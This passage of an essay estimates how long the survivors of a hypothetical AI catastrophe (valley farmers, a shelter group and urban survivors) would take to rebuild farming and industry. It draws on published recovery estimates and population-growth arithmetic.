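| Foraging to early farming | About 2,000 years, perhaps 500 | Archaeology of the Near East and of past population declines | Several times, all fairly recently |
| Early farming to a complex pre-industrial society | 2,500 years | 23 regional histories | Many times |
| Pre-industrial to industrial society | 500 years | Share of workers in farming since 1300 | Once |

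All the stages together take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Jehn took a typical case for each stage from different places, so no single society has gone through them all at this pace. He calls the estimates very rough, and they assume good conditions throughout. The first row would seldom apply after an AI catastrophe, because many survivors would still have wheat and goats, and the rest would know that crops can be grown from seed.

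The likelihood of industrialisation is harder to judge because it arose independently only once. It may have needed a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages, colonies and scientific culture. Or it may have been likely to happen somewhere, with other countries copying Britain before they could get there on their own. Farming provides better evidence because several groups invented it independently, too far apart to copy one another.

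Song dynasty China came close to industrialising, according to some historians. Between 980 and 1101 the number of registered households nearly tripled, and the Chinese had blast furnaces, water-powered textile machinery and ships that carried hundreds of tons. Growth stalled in the thirteenth century as the dynasty fell. Optimists can blame bad luck for China's failure to industrialise, while pessimists can point out that it failed despite having nearly all the ingredients.

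Past collapses were also regional, and no known event in history has killed more than about a fifth of humanity. When the western Roman Empire fell, Constantinople lasted another thousand years, and scholars there and in the Islamic world preserved and added to ancient learning. Even with neighbours to learn from, the city of Rome didn't regain its peak population until the 1930s. Europeans also largely lost the ability to make Roman-style concrete, even though the Pantheon was still standing. The Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* quotes a passage that makes a similar point, that aqueducts are worthless without a society to maintain them.

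Survivors of an AI catastrophe would have no equivalent of Constantinople, but they would have printed books, which the Romans did not. It is hard to say which difference matters more. Books would help most with inventions that people could make but haven't thought of. Jehn notes that Europeans could have built wheelbarrows long before they did, because they lacked only the idea.

Jehn also describes an analysis of radiocarbon dates that tracked populations over 30,000 years. Most declines lasted 100 to 500 years, the longest lasted 2,000, and societies that had suffered more declines recovered faster. He infers that modern civilisation, which has experienced few declines, might recover slowly. By the same reasoning, farmers who already cope with droughts and failed harvests might do better than people who have always relied on supermarkets.

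### How likely is recovery?

MacAskill thinks humanity could rebuild even if 99% of people died. Ord is also optimistic, partly because survivors would inherit crops, animals and ruined cities full of metal. Reforging old railings is easier than smelting ore. Both arguments are strong for farming and metalworking but weaker for industry, where survivors need people in many trades at once.

Rodriguez tried to put numbers on the risk that technology would stagnate. She treated industrialisation as something with the same small chance of starting every year. If the average wait is m years, the chance that it has started by year t is:

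P = 1 − e^(−t/m)

Humanity took roughly 10,000 years to get from farming to industry. Rodriguez used an average wait for industry of 10,000 years as her best guess and 90,000 as a pessimistic one, in case Britain was very lucky to industrialise when it did. She meant the best guess to give a 50% chance of industrialising as early as humanity did, but that would require an average of about 14,400 years. An average of 10,000 gives a 63% chance, though this error is small compared with the other uncertainties.

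She then estimated how much faster survivors would progress because of what they inherited.

| Influence | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Scarcer resources, but leftover goods and materials | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Books and other knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Dislike of technology after the catastrophe | 0.9 to 1 times |
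| All five multiplied | 2.7 to 90 times |

Dividing the two waits by the total gives 100 to 3,700 years in the best case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in the pessimistic case. Rodriguez put the natural risk of extinction at 1 in 870,000 a year. She compared these times with that risk and estimated a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovery.

Nearly all of the speed-up comes from institutions, a factor Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without that factor, survivors would progress between half as fast and nine times as fast as their ancestors, and the best case would take 1,100 to 18,000 years. Institutions might be the first thing lost after an AI catastrophe. A person alone in a suburb may believe in property rights and the scientific method but has no court or laboratory.

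The calculation also overstates the chance of recovery because it assumes that industry always returns, given enough time, unless something natural kills everyone first. It leaves out permanent traps, such as energy too expensive for growth, or another AI. Rodriguez now thinks stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

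Some of her readers thought she was far too pessimistic. One guessed that survivors could get from foraging to industry in about 200 years, because people with diagrams and old machines would know what to build. Another expected twentieth-century technology within ten years of most collapses. These timelines are plausible for getting old machines to work, but not for building replacements after a catastrophe as severe as the one in the example. At 1% annual growth, 75,000 people would become only about 200,000 in a century, still too few for most of the trades needed.

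Jehn's estimate of 500 years for the last stage looks more reasonable, and might be too long. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years by adopting technology that other countries already had. Survivors would have the textbooks China had but couldn't buy equipment such as turbines from anyone, so they would probably be slower than China and faster than Britain.

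In *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (2023), Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, considers permanent collapse unlikely but possible. He is more concerned with which political and ethical systems would dominate a recovered world, since they could be much worse than today's. Estimates of recovery times leave this out, so a slave society with steam engines would count as a success.

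Luke Kemp argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that modern people are more exposed to collapse than earlier ones. When an ancient state fell, most of its subjects were farmers who could stop paying taxes and keep farming. Few people in a modern city could do that. This is a good reason to doubt comparisons with Rome, but it applies much more to the urban survivors than to those in the valley. Kemp doesn't consider collapse inevitable. He wants countries to reduce nuclear stockpiles and emissions and become more democratic.

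### How far the three populations would get

The industrial societies in the earlier estimates needed 40,000, 500,000 and ten million people. At 1% growth, the example populations would reach those sizes after the following times.

| Starting population | 40,000 people | 500,000 people | 10 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 5,000 in the valley | 210 years | 460 years | 760 years |
| B: 150 in the shelter | 560 years | 820 years | 1,120 years |
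| C: 75,000 urban survivors, if united | Already there | 190 years | 490 years |
| A and B together | 210 years | 460 years | 760 years |
| A and C together | Already there | 180 years | 490 years |

These are the minimum times each group would need at that growth rate, assuming nothing interrupts growth and people keep their skills in the meantime.

#### The valley

The farmers can farm securely from the first day, unless the climate changes. If they have a smith, or meet one, they could make hoes from scrap metal within a few years. They could build watermills within a generation, or sooner if somebody has seen one.

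They would then stall, probably for centuries, because most of the 500 people free for industrial work would be needed as smiths, millwrights, potters and other village craftspeople.

To go further they would need half a million people, far more than the valley could feed. Those people would have to spread over a large region and trade with one another, which takes roads, markets and some kind of government. Growing to that number would alone take 460 years. Jehn's figure of 2,500 years for building a complex pre-industrial society suggests that organisation could take much longer. The farmers' descendants could learn from ruins, and from books if they could still read, so they might need somewhere between 460 and 2,500 years.

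#### The shelter

The people in the shelter start with the highest level of technology, but it declines over time. On the first day they may have electric light, a radio, medicines and a workshop. Most of this equipment will fail within a few decades, and they will have about 15 people to repair it.

The engineers are most likely to stall at farming, because they would have to spend their first years growing food, while the machines were still in good condition. If the first two harvests went well, the group might become a village with unusually clean water and a generator made from car parts. Their great-grandchildren would probably live much like the people in the valley, but in a smaller and less secure community.

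#### The urban survivors

Most of the 75,000 would stall at farming too if they stayed alone. If they gathered in 100 towns, they could start working scrap immediately and grow their own food within a few years.

If they united, they could just about support the simplest kind of industrial society. Within a generation or two, this might include small steam engines, repaired motors and basic chemicals. They probably couldn't make antibiotics on a useful scale until they numbered several hundred thousand.

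Their ages are the main threat to this plan, because deaths would probably exceed births at first. If the population fell by half, to 37,500, it would be below the minimum for the simplest industry. The 190 years in the table would begin only once births exceeded deaths.

### If two of them meet

Adding the shelter's 150 people to the valley's 5,000 makes no visible difference in the table, because the population grows by only 3%. The valley would need only 3% more grain to feed them, and they would be valuable for what they could teach.

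The shelter's engineers would be dead long before the valley had enough people for industry. At 1% annual growth, the valley would need about 200 years, or roughly seven generations, to reach 40,000 people. Any skill that nobody used in that time would survive only on paper. The engineers would therefore do best to teach skills the valley could use every day, such as building better waterwheels, running a lathe and repairing small generators, rather than chip design.

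The shelter's doctor might matter more than all the engineers. If the doctor improved hygiene and midwifery enough to raise the valley's population growth from 0.5% to 1% a year, the time needed to reach 500,000 people would fall from about 920 years to 460. The newcomers should spend some time in quarantine before they mix with the valley's people.

A meeting could also go badly if the people from the shelter had guns and the only antibiotics, because they might govern the farmers instead of joining them. Technology might then recover faster, but Belfield worries about this kind of society.

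The valley farmers and the urban survivors would be the best combination for rebuilding industry if they were close enough to meet. The urban group has more people, as well as metal and libraries, and the farmers know how to grow food without fuel. If 100 farmers each moved to a different town, each would have to train about 125 people to fill the 12,500 farm jobs. They would teach best in places with soil and weather like their own, so Alpine farmers would be more useful in Austria than in southern Spain. The valley shouldn't take in all the urban survivors, because it would have to feed 15 newcomers for every resident.

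The shelter could help the urban survivors mainly by bringing them together. It would add only 0.2% to their numbers, and they would already have more nurses and mechanics than the shelter. But if its radio broadcasts helped them gather in the first year instead of the tenth, far more of the older experts would still be alive to train apprentices.
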